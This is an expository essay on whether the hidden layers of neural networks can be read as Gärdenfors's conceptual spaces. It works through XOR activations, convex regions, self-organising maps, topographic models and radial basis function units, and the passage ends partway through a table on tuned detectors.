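# Reading the hidden layers of neural networks as conceptual spaces

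## Conceptual spaces, hidden layers and the claim that connects them

A conceptual space represents information geometrically. Its dimensions are qualities such as hue, pitch or weight. Each thing is a point in the space, and the greater the distance between two points, the less alike the two things are. A concept is a region. Peter Gärdenfors, a cognitive scientist at Lund University in Sweden, developed the theory from about 1990 and presented it in his book *Conceptual Spaces* (2000).

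Artificial neural networks also turn things into points, because each layer converts its input into a list of numbers that can be treated as a position in a space. Several authors have therefore proposed reading a network's middle layers, which are hard to interpret, as conceptual spaces, or building those layers to be conceptual spaces.

### Hidden layers and activation space

A neural network consists of simple units in layers, and each unit passes a number on to the next layer. Grosse, in *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a set of lecture notes, writes the activation *a* of a unit as

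a = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the x's are the numbers that arrive, the w's are the weights of the connections, b is a constant called the bias, and φ is a fixed function, usually a nonlinear one. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the last layer gives the desired outputs. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook *Deep Learning*, explains the name: the training data show the right output for each input, but not what the layers in between should produce.

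The chapter works through a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Its task is "exclusive or" (XOR): the output should be 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. No weighted sum of the two inputs can do this. The hidden units make it possible by computing

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

after which the output unit computes y = h₁ − 2h₂.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Hidden layer (h₁, h₂) | Output y |
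| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 |

The activation space of this layer is the plane with h₁ on one axis and h₂ on the other. Similarly, a layer of a thousand units has an activation space with a thousand axes. The hidden layer rearranges the inputs. The points (0, 1) and (1, 0), which were √2 apart, now coincide, and the distance between (0, 0) and (1, 1) has grown from √2 to √5.

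The axes here have meanings that can be put into words. The unit h₁ counts the ones in the input, and h₂ is active only if both inputs are 1. The axes are this clear because the weights were chosen by hand. According to the textbook, training would usually not find such clean numbers, and its solution would depend on the starting values. Grosse solves the same task with different hidden units, one that switches on if at least one input is 1 and another that switches on if both are. In that network the input (1, 1) lands on the point (1, 1), only √2 from the origin. So two networks can give identical answers with different internal geometries.

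### What a conceptual space consists of

A conceptual space is built from quality dimensions, which Gärdenfors (2004), in *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation*, describes as the ways people and animals judge stimuli to be similar or different. Each dimension has a shape. Weight is a half-line that starts at zero, hue is a circle, and kinship is a set of discrete positions. Some dimensions are probably innate, while people learn others. Small children confuse the volume of a liquid with its height in the glass, and nobody distinguished mass from weight until physicists needed the distinction.

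Gärdenfors also distinguishes psychological dimensions from those that science uses to describe the physical world. For example, Balkenius and Gärdenfors (2016) point out in *Spaces in the Brain* that the colour signals from the receptors in the human eye form a cube, the colours that people experience form a double cone, and neither directly copies the light spectrum. A network that takes in pixel values starts from physical measurements, so if one of its layers is a conceptual space of colour in the psychological sense, the network must have changed the shape of the space.

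Two dimensions are integral if a thing cannot have a value on one without having a value on the other. For example, a colour with a hue must also have some brightness. Dimensions that are not integral are separable, like size and hue. In *What is a domain?*, Gärdenfors and Löhndorf (2013) define a domain as a set of integral dimensions that are separable from all other dimensions. Colour is a domain in this sense, and so is sound, which has the dimensions of pitch and loudness.

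Psychologists have tests for integrality. In one, people sort stimuli by a single dimension, such as size, as fast as they can, while hue either stays constant or varies. If they are slower when hue varies, they cannot ignore hue while attending to size, and the two dimensions count as integral. In another test, the two dimensions vary together, so that each predicts the other, and they count as integral if this speeds people up. Both tests rely on human reaction times, so a researcher who wants to find domains in a network needs a substitute.

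The space also needs a measure of distance. In *Reasoning about Categories in Conceptual Spaces*, Gärdenfors and Williams take a smaller distance to mean greater similarity. The relation need not be linear, and similarity may fall off exponentially as distance grows. To find the space for a given kind of stimulus, researchers commonly collect similarity judgments and apply multidimensional scaling, which arranges points in a few dimensions so that their distances match the judgments.

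A point b lies between a and c if the distance from a to b plus the distance from b to c equals the distance from a to c. A region is convex if it contains every point between any two of its points. Gärdenfors's central proposal, Criterion P, is that a natural concept is a convex region of a conceptual space. For example, if two objects are red, anything whose colour lies between theirs is red too. He regards convexity as necessary for a natural concept but perhaps not sufficient.

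Hernández Conde's *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* sets out the full theory, in which a property is a convex region of a single domain. Adjectives typically name properties. A concept named by a noun combines such regions from several domains, with weights for how much each domain matters and information about how the regions are correlated. The concept of an apple, for example, would combine regions for colour, shape, taste and so on.

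The evidence for convexity comes mostly from perception. Gärdenfors cites Berlin and Kay's work on basic colour terms across languages, and a 1961 study in which Fairbanks and Grubb recorded American English vowels. When the vowels are plotted by their first two formants (frequencies that sound together with the basic pitch), the clear examples of each vowel fall in convex regions. There is much less evidence outside perception. In 2004 Gärdenfors wrote that the main obstacle to applying the theory was not knowing the relevant dimensions, and *Abstract Concept Modelling in Conceptual Spaces* (2026) still lists finding appropriate dimensions as a difficulty, especially for abstract concepts.

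### Sorting colours by the nearest prototype

Human colour space has three dimensions: hue, saturation (from grey to vivid) and brightness. If brightness is fixed, an angle gives a colour's hue and a distance from the grey centre gives its saturation. In the example that follows, red is at 0 degrees, yellow is at 90 degrees, and saturation runs from 0 to 12. Each angle and distance is then converted into ordinary x and y coordinates. The positions are illustrative, not measured.

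A prototype is the most typical point of a concept. Let the prototype of red be (8, 0) and the prototype of yellow (0, 6), and let each colour belong to whichever prototype is nearer. This rule divides the space into cells, one per prototype, and the result is a Voronoi tessellation. The border consists of the points at equal distance from both prototypes:

(x − 8)² + y² = x² + (y − 6)²

The squares cancel, leaving the straight line 4x − 3y = 7. Colours with 4x − 3y greater than 7 are red, and those with a smaller value are yellow.

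| Colour | Position | Distance to red | Distance to yellow | Category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brick | (6, 2) | 2.83 | 7.21 | red |
| Amber | (2, 5) | 7.81 | 2.24 | yellow |
| Muted orange | (4, 4) | 5.66 | 4.47 | yellow |
| Vivid orange | (8, 8) | 8.00 | 8.25 | red |
| Grey | (0, 0) | 8.00 | 6.00 | yellow |

Suppose the new colour is the muted orange. It lies nearer to the yellow prototype, so the rule classifies it as yellow. The vivid orange has the same hue, 45 degrees, but the rule classifies it as red because saturation also affects the distance. The rule wrongly classifies grey as yellow because it always picks the nearest prototype, however far away it is. A usable colour space therefore needs a prototype for grey or a limit on distance.

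Both cells are convex. Along a straight line between two red points, 4x − 3y changes steadily, so it cannot drop below 7 on the way. For example, it is 18 for brick, 8 for vivid orange and 13 for the colour halfway between them.

This result depends on the measure of distance. Gärdenfors and Williams note that Voronoi cells are convex under Euclidean (straight-line) distance, but not always under Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences along each axis. The same colours provide a counterexample. Under Manhattan distance, brick and vivid orange are still red, and they lie 8 apart. The colour (6, 7) is 5 from brick and 3 from vivid orange, so it counts as lying between them. Yet it is 9 from the red prototype and 7 from the yellow one, so it is not red. A weaker property still holds, which is that every point between a member of the category and its prototype also belongs to the category.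 Balkenius and Gärdenfors write that Voronoi tessellations always give convex cells, but this is too strong unless a suitable distance has already been chosen.

### Why put geometry between networks and symbols

In *Symbolic, Conceptual and Subconceptual Representations*, Gärdenfors distinguishes three levels for describing how a mind or machine represents information. On the symbolic level, a system manipulates expressions by rules that don't depend on what the expressions mean. The subconceptual level consists only of receptors or units and their activity, as in a neural network. The conceptual level lies between these two and consists of conceptual spaces. Seeing something red is a pattern of receptor activity on the subconceptual level, a point in colour space on the conceptual level, and the sentence "x is red" on the symbolic level. The sentence carries less information than the point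 because many points correspond to red.

Gärdenfors objects that a logical system can combine the predicates it has, but logic alone can't account for where new ones come from or how their meanings change with experience. Such a system also handles similarity badly, and it faces what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem: if each symbol connects only to other symbols, nothing gives any of them a meaning. Gärdenfors addresses these problems by connecting symbols to regions in conceptual spaces.

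His complaint about networks is nearly the opposite. The information they take in is too rich and unstructured, and people may be unable to say what a network represents even when they know that it sorts its inputs correctly. A network can be treated as a space with one dimension per neuron, but on the conceptual level the same information should need only a small number of dimensions. In the 2004 paper, he writes that the symbolic level is too coarse for many purposes and the network level too fine-grained.

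Gärdenfors considers the objection that some neural networks already organise information along a few dimensions, so no further level is necessary. He answers that networks generally need a great deal of training to learn similarities, and that engineers who speed this up by building in the right structure are using knowledge from the conceptual level. This is a fair point about efficiency, but it does not show that a network trained at length lacks such dimensions.

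Gärdenfors (1992), in *Three Levels of Inductive Inference*, treats the levels as perspectives on a single system, whereas Harnad had proposed a similar threefold division into separate systems, each resting on the one below. On Gärdenfors's view, a hidden layer can be a conceptual space without any extra component if it can be described in terms of a few qualities. Finding that description is difficult, and Gärdenfors says in both papers that there is "no general recipe" for working out what the dimensions of a network's space mean.

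### The claim about hidden layers

In *Representational Issues in the Debate on the Standard Model of the Mind*, Chella, Frixione and Lieto (2017) suggest that conceptual spaces can help with this difficulty. They discuss cognitive architectures, which are computer models of the mind as a whole. Many of these architectures use neural networks for perception, and those networks are opaque. They claim that the theory of conceptual spaces is "a sort of designing style" for more transparent networks, and that it can make hidden layers easier to ground and interpret.

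Lieto, Chella and Frixione (2017) make the same claim, in the same words, in a longer paper, *Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures*. They grant that any network already has a simple geometric description, in which each layer is a space and the weights between two layers transform one space into the next. People can use the training data and the network's design to interpret the input and output spaces, but the hidden spaces usually remain obscure. So the theory of conceptual spaces has to add meaning to the geometry.

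The claim has three parts, and each needs a different kind of support. One part is design advice for engineers, who might give each domain its own group of units or make units respond to distance from a prototype. One could test this advice by building such networks and checking whether people understand them better and how much the design reduces performance.

Interpretation starts from an already trained network, possibly one trained with no thought of conceptual spaces. The claim here is that dimensions, distances and regions correctly describe how the hidden layer is organised. Whether they do depends on what training produced, so an engineer cannot make the claim true by good design. It may hold for some layers and not for others.

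Grounding means tying internal states to perception. Lieto and colleagues observe that neural networks have an advantage over symbolic systems here, because they receive images and signals directly from sensors. But a causal connection to a camera does not determine which quality a state represents. Under the conceptual-space proposal, a hidden-layer state would be grounded because its position corresponds to a perceivable quality, such as a certain hue. This differs from grounding symbols, where Gärdenfors gives a word its meaning by linking it to a region of a space. Grounding a hidden layer requires linking the space itself to qualities a perceiver can tell apart.

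Both papers argue for the claim without reporting an experiment. They draw on Gärdenfors's earlier reading of self-organising maps, which place similar inputs near each other on a grid, and Balkenius's earlier reading of radial basis function networks, in which a group of units tuned to different values serves as a set of integral dimensions. These examples show that the design part can work in principle. They provide less evidence about interpretation, because both kinds of network have nearness built in, unlike an ordinary hidden layer.

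A footnote in the longer paper makes the case harder. It concerns word embeddings, which represent word meanings as points in a many-dimensional space learned from large amounts of text. Lieto and colleagues deny that such a space is a conceptual space, partly because its dimensions are "essentially meaningless". That standard is sensible, but an ordinary trained hidden layer also has many axes to which nobody has assigned a meaning, so by the same standard it is not a conceptual space until somebody finds its quality dimensions.

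### Four questions to put to a hidden layer

To decide whether a particular layer is a conceptual space, we have to ask whether it has meaningful dimensions, whether its distances track similarity, whether its concepts are convex regions, and whether the network uses this geometry. A layer can meet some of these conditions and not others, and the XOR network is small enough to show how.

Its dimensions are meaningful, since h₁ counts ones and h₂ detects a pair of them. In a larger trained network, the meaningful directions may each combine many units, or there may be none. Convex regions and well-behaved distances would not show whether the dimensions are meaningful, because rotating the space preserves Euclidean distances and convexity but changes what each axis measures.

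Whether distances in a hidden layer track similarity depends on what counts as similar. The XOR layer maps (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the same point. The two inputs are equivalent for the task, but anyone looking at them can tell them apart. Gärdenfors's theory concerns similarity as people or animals judge it, so a layer that merely groups inputs by the right answer has not met the condition that distances track similarity. Testing that condition requires comparing the layer's distances with data from outside the network.

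In the little network's input plane, (0, 0) and (1, 1) both have the answer 0, but the network gives 1 for the point halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5), so the region for 0 is not convex. In the hidden layer, the point halfway between their representations is (1, 0.5), where the output unit gives 0, as convexity requires. However, no input produces (1, 0.5), because h₂ stays at zero until h₁ exceeds 1. Anyone testing for convexity therefore has to decide whether to count points that no input produces. Convexity can also be measured in large models. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of the vision model DINO that relates its own account to Gärdenfors's regions and prototypes, cites recent analyses that found convex organisation in activations.

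A layer could have all of this without the rest of the network using it. In the XOR network, the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) are further apart in the hidden layer than any other pair, yet they produce the same output. The input (1, 0) is closer to both but produces a different output. An observer can measure these distances, but the output unit only computes h₁ − 2h₂, which is the same for any two points on a line in the direction (2, 1), however far apart they are.

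## Self-organising maps as low-dimensional spaces

Training a self-organising map (SOM) places similar inputs near each other, which nothing in the design of the XOR network does. The SOM's units sit at fixed positions on a grid, usually two-dimensional, and after training neighbouring units respond to similar inputs. Teuvo Kohonen, a Finnish computer scientist, introduced the method in 1982, and Gärdenfors used it as an early example of a network that produces something like a conceptual space.

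### Kohonen's algorithm

Each unit has as many weights as the input has numbers, so its weights mark a position in the input space. Training starts from random weights and needs no labels. For every input, the algorithm does the following:

1. It finds the unit whose weights lie nearest the input, called the best-matching unit.
2. It moves that unit's weights part of the way towards the input.
3. It moves the weights of the unit's neighbours on the grid towards the input as well, but by a smaller fraction.

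The neighbourhood shrinks during training. At first, each input adjusts a large part of the grid, which puts the map in rough order. Later, each input adjusts only a few units, which refines the local detail.

The new weights of a unit are

w + η · h · (x − w)

where x is the input, w the old weights, η the learning rate and h the neighbour factor. This factor is 1 for the best-matching unit and falls with distance on the grid. Suppose three units, A, B and C, stand in a row and have one weight each. The input is 0.6, the learning rate is 0.5, and the neighbour factor is 0.5 for units one step away.

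| Unit | Old weight | Distance to input | Fraction moved | New weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.825 |

B wins and moves halfway to the input. A and C are each one step from B on the grid, so both move a quarter of the way, even though C matches the input better than A does. The fraction depends only on a unit's grid distance from the winner.

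A trained map therefore involves two spaces. In the input space, the units' weights act as the prototypes of a Voronoi tessellation, so the inputs assigned to each unit form a convex region under Euclidean distance. The other space is the grid, which has its own coordinates and distances and only two dimensions.

### What Gärdenfors claims for the map

In his 1997 chapter on the three levels of representation, Gärdenfors describes Kohonen's networks as systems that reduce receptor input to a few dimensions. For example, a map trained on thousand-number signals can replace each signal with two numbers, the row and column of the best-matching unit.

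He writes that conceptual dimensions "emerge" from self-organising systems, and he grants that a Kohonen network holds information very much as a conceptual space does. For biological support, he points to the many topographic maps in the brain, where neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring places on the retina, neighbouring parts of the body or neighbouring sound frequencies.

On this reading, an input is a point on the grid, the number of steps between two points measures how different the inputs are, and a concept is a region of the grid. The chapter draws this comparison but does not work through a trained map, identify the qualities along its axes or show that concepts form convex regions on it. Chella and colleagues cite the book *Conceptual Spaces* for Gärdenfors's treatment of SOMs, which they call a "simple analysis", and describe the later work on radial basis function networks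 as more developed.

Gärdenfors kept the idea of dimension reduction in later work. *From Sensations to Concepts* (Gärdenfors, 2018) proposes that children detect what stays constant in their sensory input, and that this reduces the input's dimensions and produces the domains of space, objects and actions. But a conceptual space also requires dimensions that correspond to qualities, and a method can reduce a thousand numbers to two without meeting that requirement.

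### Where the grid and the qualities come apart

The axes of the grid need not correspond to quality dimensions. The learning rule uses only the distances between units on the grid, so rotating a square map by ninety degrees swaps its rows and columns but leaves it equally good. Brightness might vary along the rows or along a diagonal, or it might rise and fall several times across the map.

One can check this with a component plane, which shows the weight that each unit has for one input feature, laid out on the grid. *TabSOM* (2026), a method for turning tables of data into images, uses component planes to interpret its maps. If the rows stood for brightness, the component plane of brightness would change steadily from row to row and stay constant within each row. However, this check works only for features that the input already lists. If the input consists of pixels, each component plane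 shows the weights for one pixel and does not directly show where the map represents brightness or shape.

Distances on the grid also match distances in the input space only roughly. *Finding Concept Representations in Neural Networks with Self-Organizing Maps* (d'Aquin, 2023) says that the first reflect the second, without this qualification. Suppose a row of five units is trained on the inputs 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, and each unit ends up matching a different one. The inputs 0.1 and 0.4 differ by 0.3 and lie three steps apart on the grid, while 0.4 and 0.9 differ by 0.5 and lie one step apart. The map places more units where there are more data, so it stretches dense regions and compresses sparse ones. This is a serious fault in a conceptual space, because grid distance then depends partly on how common a kind of input was in training, not only on how alike two things are.

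Finally, a grid has to fold if the data have more dimensions than the grid. For example, a row of four units can learn points spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1. The units can settle at the centres of the four quarters, in the order (0.25, 0.25), (0.25, 0.75), (0.75, 0.75) and (0.75, 0.25). The two end units are three steps apart on the grid, but their weights are only 0.5 apart, the same as for direct neighbours. These two units are the best and second-best matches for an input near the middle of the bottom edge.

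Researchers use such cases to measure folding. *A Feature-Major Codebook for Memory-Efficient Sparse-Binary Self-Organizing Maps* (2026) defines the topographic error as the share of inputs whose best and second-best units are not adjacent on the grid. In the example, this error is one quarter. Folding also happens when a flat grid represents colours that vary in hue, saturation and brightness, because no continuous mapping from three dimensions to two keeps all points distinct.

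A map's grid can have the right number of dimensions and still have the wrong shape. *FloatSOM* (2026) notes that regular rectangular or hexagonal grids impose a strong geometric assumption on what the map learns. For instance, a row of units that learns hues has to cut the hue circle somewhere, which puts two almost identical hues at opposite ends of the row.

### Balkenius's objections to dimensions in tissue

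Balkenius, a colleague of Gärdenfors at Lund, criticises the biological support for Gärdenfors's view. In *Are There Dimensions in the Brain?*, he considers the suggestion that the two directions of the cortical surface correspond to two quality dimensions, like the axes of a graph. He rejects it for three reasons: the surface has only two dimensions, a cell's location adds nothing to what the cell represents, and the supposed vectors in such maps do not behave like vectors. These reasons concern the brain, so each needs a separate check before anyone applies it to an artificial map.

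The usual flat SOM is limited to two dimensions. Balkenius accepts that several cortical areas together could code a space of more dimensions, but the orderly relation between stimulus and place is then lost. A programmer can define a SOM grid with three or six dimensions, but the number of units rises quickly. With ten units along each side, a three-dimensional grid has a thousand units and a six-dimensional one has a million. *A Feature-Major Codebook* describes a map of 1.05 million units on a single consumer graphics processor, so six dimensions at this coarse resolution are about as much as such a machine could hold.

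Balkenius considers the point about location more serious. A light switch and a lamp may be in the same room, but the switch controls the lamp through a wire, not by being near it. Likewise, he argues, the order of cells in the cortex at most makes it easier to route information. Gärdenfors's chapter quotes a similar view from the philosopher Paul Churchland, who calls the brain's topographic order a "wiring economy" more than a computational necessity.

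In a SOM, grid position has a causal role during training because it determines the neighbour factor. In the worked update, A moved towards the input only because it was next to B. After training, swapping the grid positions of two units without changing their weights or outgoing connections would leave every input with the same best-matching unit and later layers with the same signals. The objection therefore applies only to the trained map, and only if no later stage takes the row and column numbers as its input.

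The remaining objection concerns the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain with maps of visual, auditory and tactile space. Some researchers had described its activity as a vector space. Balkenius replies that the likeness is superficial because nobody can add, subtract or scale these representations. The 1997 chapter calls the vector the central mathematical notion of the conceptual level and expects computation there to consist of vector calculations. This weakens a possible defence of the SOM, that a conceptual space needs only distances and betweenness.

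The grid can distort even betweenness. In the row of five units above, the unit for 0.4 is halfway between the units for 0.3 and 0.9, although the midpoint of those two values is 0.6. Averaging the units' weights gives the correct midpoint, but the weights belong to the input space, not to the grid.

Balkenius's own proposal treats a dimension as a group of tuned units, wherever they are. Gärdenfors later accepted much of this. In their joint paper, they still cite topographic maps for physical space and pitch, but they write that the neural representation of most psychological spaces is unknown, and that neurons that jointly code a value need not be close together on the cortex. They also mention a proposal by Erlhagen and Schöner, in which mutual excitation links neurons so that they work like a point in a higher-dimensional topographic space. The connections determine which neurons are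 neighbours, so the space is not limited to two dimensions and neighbours need not be close together on the cortex.

### Categories as sets of units

A SOM learns without being told any categories, so a category has to be read off the trained map. Giordano, Gliozzi and Theseider Dupré (2021), in *A conditional, a fuzzy and a probabilistic interpretation of self-organising maps*, use a definition from earlier work by Gliozzi and Plunkett. The map's representation of a category is the set of best-matching units of its known members. To judge whether a new input belongs to the category, one computes the relative distance:

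relative distance = (distance from the input to the nearest of these units) / (largest distance from a known member to its own best-matching unit)

The strength of generalisation is then e to the power of minus the relative distance. Suppose a new input lies 0.2 from the nearest unit of a category. If known members lie up to 0.4 from their units, the relative distance is 0.5 and the strength is 0.61. If they all lie within 0.1, the relative distance is 2 and the strength is 0.14. So at the same distance, generalisation is weaker for a category that the map represents more precisely. According to Giordano and colleagues, this rule accounts for how the number and variability of examples affect human generalisation, which psychologists usually explain with Bayesian models.

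They use the same distances to build a logical model in which some members of a category are more typical than others. An input counts as a member if it is no further from the category's units than the most distant known member, and closer inputs are more typical. Researchers can then check general statements against the trained map. For example, "typical elephants are big" holds if every best-matching unit for elephants falls within the limit for big animals.

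The stricter statement "all elephants are big" must also account for the distance between individual elephants and the elephant units. Suppose the elephant units lie at most 0.3 from the nearest unit for big animals, elephants lie up to 0.4 from the elephant units, and the limit for big animals is 0.5. The statement about typical elephants holds, since 0.3 is below 0.5. The statement about all elephants is not guaranteed, since 0.3 plus 0.4 exceeds 0.5. The lack of a guarantee is appropriate if the training data included baby elephants, which may not be big.

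This construction connects a network to symbols, which is what Gärdenfors wanted the conceptual level to do, but it differs from his theory in two ways. It measures distances only between inputs and weights, so it does not use the geometry of the grid. Its categories also need not be convex. If a category has units at 0.2 and 0.8 and a limit of 0.1, then 0.2 and 0.8 are members and 0.5 is not. A category whose members all share one best-matching unit is a ball around that unit and therefore convex, but the definition allows a category to have several such units.

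### Maps fitted to trained layers

A SOM can also be used to examine another network. d'Aquin runs a dataset through a trained network, records the activations of a whole layer for each example, and trains a SOM of 15 × 15 units on them. The share of examples assigned to each SOM unit gives a base map of the layer. Repeating this calculation for only the examples of one concept, such as French painters, gives a concept map on the same grid. If the concept map differs clearly from the base map, the layer represents examples of the concept as a distinct group.

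d'Aquin tried four measures of how well a layer represents a concept:

- the inverse of the concept map's entropy, which is high if a few units win most of the examples
- the best F-measure of any single unit, which is high if one unit wins most examples of the concept and few others
- the cosine distance between the concept map and the base map
- the relative entropy of the concept map with respect to the base map

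Relative entropy is the sum, over all units, of p log(p/q), where p is the unit's share of the concept's examples and q its share of all examples. If four units each have a quarter of all examples, and a concept's examples are split equally between two of them, the relative entropy is log 2, or about 0.69.

To choose between the measures, d'Aquin assumed that the classes a network learns to predict should be clearer in its later layers than in its earlier ones. The test network used a painter's biography to predict whether a major museum shows the painter's work, with 72.6% accuracy. Relative entropy rose towards the output for both classes, ranging from 0.039 to 0.52, while the other measures behaved differently for the two classes.

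With this measure, d'Aquin found that "painters from Florence" stood out in the last hidden layer, close to the decision. "Painters from Antwerp" and "painters from New York City" stood out in the first layer, which suggests that their biographies use distinctive words. The most strongly represented categories often concerned places and personal attributes rather than the painters' work. A larger network estimated age from photographs with an average error of 6.44 years. In this network, ethnicity had higher relative entropy than gender on average, which d'Aquin notes may reflect different age distributions in the data.

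These results show that hidden layers group examples by concepts that nobody labelled during training. They are weaker evidence that the map is a conceptual space, because none of the four measures depends on where a unit is on the grid. Shuffling the 225 units after training would not change any of the scores. The grid helps people see patterns in the pictures, but in the calculations the SOM only sorts activations into clusters.

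Relative entropy also depends on the number of examples, so comparing one concept across layers is safer than ranking concepts of different sizes. The dataset has 151 French painters, so at least 74 of the 225 units are the best match for none of them. If the whole dataset were spread evenly over the map, the relative entropy would therefore be at least 0.40, even for 151 painters picked at random. For a concept with 20 examples, the minimum would be 2.4.

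### Deep networks with map-like layers

More recent work puts the grid inside the deep network. Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, trained a language model similar to GPT-2 whose layers each have 784 units on a 28 × 28 grid. Besides predicting the next word, the model had to minimise a spatial loss for each layer:

spatial loss = ½ (1 − corr(r, d))

Here r lists how strongly the activations of each pair of units correlate, and d lists the inverse of each pair's distance on the grid. The loss is low when nearby units have similar activations and distant ones do not. Rathi and colleagues gave each layer a different random arrangement of units to prevent the model from copying one pattern from layer to layer.

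They then measured whether units that prefer verbs or nouns cluster together, using Moran's I, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high if neighbours have similar values. They repeated the measurement after blurring the activations to imitate a brain scan. The table also gives scores for grammar (BLiMP), general language tasks (GLUE) and predicting human brain activity (Brain-Score).

| Measure | TopoLM | Same model without spatial loss |
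| --- | --- | --- |
| Verb–noun clustering | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Verb–noun clustering after blurring | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| BLiMP | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| GLUE | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Brain-Score | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The spatial loss clearly creates clusters and reduces performance only slightly. The unblurred figures are better evidence, because blurring alone raises the ordinary model's figure from 0.11 to 0.60. For comparison, human brain scans gave 0.96. *Topoformer* (2025) also reports topographic order in a BERT language model, obtained by restricting units to local connections. When Rathi and colleagues tested that model, its verb–noun maps were smooth, but few units had a statistically significant preference. So a smooth map does not guarantee that its clusters match a given human category.

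TopoLM differs more fundamentally from Kohonen's map in that its grid arranges the units, which are the axes of the activation space, rather than the inputs. A SOM places each input at one point on the grid, the position of its best-matching unit, whereas TopoLM represents each input as a pattern of activity over the whole grid. A cluster of verb units in TopoLM is therefore a group of axes that behave alike, rather than a concept in Gärdenfors's sense, which is a region of points.

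A sheet of this kind can still contain something like a quality dimension. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a model for images, sound and language so that all its layers share one sheet. The units' preferred position in the visual field changes smoothly across one part of the sheet, and their preferred sound frequency changes smoothly across another. Nobody trained the model to form these maps. On these parts, a direction on the sheet corresponds to a perceivable quality, as in the brain areas that Gärdenfors cites.

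The sheet also has a cluster of 339 face-selective units, whose responses to ten kinds of stimuli correlate at 0.88 with those of the human face area. But a version trained without the spatial loss reproduced the human response profiles about equally well, so the responses do not depend on how the units are arranged, much as Balkenius would expect. AlKhamissi and colleagues also report that driving or suppressing a cluster selectively biases or impairs the model's perception. This shows that the units contribute to perception, but not that their location matters.

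In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) tested whether map-like training makes an image classifier easier to interpret. Their training penalised differences between the weights of adjacent units, which has a similar effect to Kohonen's neighbour rule. For each of 20 classes, they took the 16 units most active for that class and copied their activations from an image of the class into the network while it processed another image. They compared the resulting change in the network's output with the change from copying 16 random units.

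| Strength of penalty | Effect relative to random units | Mean grid distance between the 16 units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.68 | 10.60 |
| 0.1 | 2.27 | 10.53 |
| 1.0 | 2.79 | 9.95 |

Ranka and colleagues call these sets topographic clusters, but they chose the units by activation, not position. Random units would be 10.62 apart on average, so even under the strongest penalty the sets are only slightly more compact than chance. With the penalty at 0.1, the causal effect rose considerably although the units were not measurably closer together, so closeness on the grid cannot explain that increase. Individual units did not become more selective either. On a scale where 1 means that a unit responds to a single class, the average was 0.234 without the penalty and 0.236 with the strongest one. Judging by image classes, then, the training did not give the individual axes clearer meanings.

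## Radial basis function networks: a dimension as a group of tuned units

Balkenius objected to maps on the grounds that a unit's place on the grid adds nothing to what the unit represents. If he is right, a quality dimension has to lie in how units respond. He proposed that a dimension is a group of units, each tuned to a different value of the same quality. The radial basis function (RBF) network is an artificial network built from such units.

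### The network layer by layer

An RBF network has three layers. The input layer holds the stimulus as a list of numbers. Each unit in the hidden layer has a centre, a point in the input space, and its activity depends on how far the input lies from that centre. The output layer adds up the hidden activities, each multiplied by a weight.

Stöckel (2020), in *Assorted Notes on Radial Basis Functions*, gives the general form of a hidden unit as a function of a distance, where both the function and the measure of distance are open to choice. The usual choice is the Gaussian unit:

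a = exp(−d² / (2σ²))

Here d is the distance from the input to the centre and σ is the unit's width. The activity is 1 when the input is at the centre, 0.61 at a distance of one width and 0.14 at two widths. (Stöckel leaves out the factor 2, which only changes what counts as one width.) A unit can also have different widths in different directions, so that it reacts more sharply to changes in hue than in brightness, for example.

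A hidden unit in the XOR network becomes more active the further the input moves in one direction, so no input activates it most. A Gaussian unit responds only to inputs in a small region and is most active for a single input, its prototype, which is stored in the network's parameters.

In the classical method, the engineer fixes the hidden layer first and trains only the output weights. The centres may be randomly chosen training examples, the middles of clusters in the data, or points spread evenly over the input space. The engineer can also train the centres and widths, but this can be slow. In Stöckel's experiment, a single simplified unit in two dimensions took about 35,000 steps to learn its five parameters, though Stöckel warns that this result has limited relevance for whole networks.

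With enough hidden units, an RBF network can approximate any mapping between spaces of finite dimension. Other networks with hidden layers can do the same, so the reason to read an RBF network's hidden layer as a conceptual space has to come from how its units are tuned rather than from this ability.

### Balkenius's definition of a dimension

Hulth, de Léon and Wallin (1999) published *Are There Dimensions in the Brain?* in *Spinning Ideas*, a collection of essays for Gärdenfors's fiftieth birthday. In it, Balkenius considers whether single cells could code dimensions. Some cells do, if pressure on the tip of the left index finger counts as a dimension. But researchers who looked for more general qualities mostly found cells that respond to very specific stimuli, often only in a certain context. For example, some cells respond to faces, but none respond to noses or to the length of a nose.

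Balkenius therefore describes cortical cells as tuned detectors. A detector responds most to one stimulus and less as the stimulus moves away from it in any direction. One detector cannot stand for a dimension, because the same activity may mean a value just below the preferred one or just above it. On Balkenius's definition, a quality dimension is a collection of detectors that together cover all its values at several scales:

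Rᵢ(p) = Gᵢ(p − cᵢ)

In this formula, p is the value of the stimulus on the dimension, cᵢ is the preferred value of detector i, Gᵢ is a Gaussian with its own width, and Rᵢ is the detector's activity. The list of activities represents p.

The scales matter because a brain has to both distinguish and generalise. Suppose three detectors all prefer the value 0.5 but have different widths:

| Detector | Activity at 0.5 | Activity at 0.6 | Activity at 0.8 |
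| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine (width 0.1) | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Medium (width 0.25) | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Coarse (width 0.5) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.84 |

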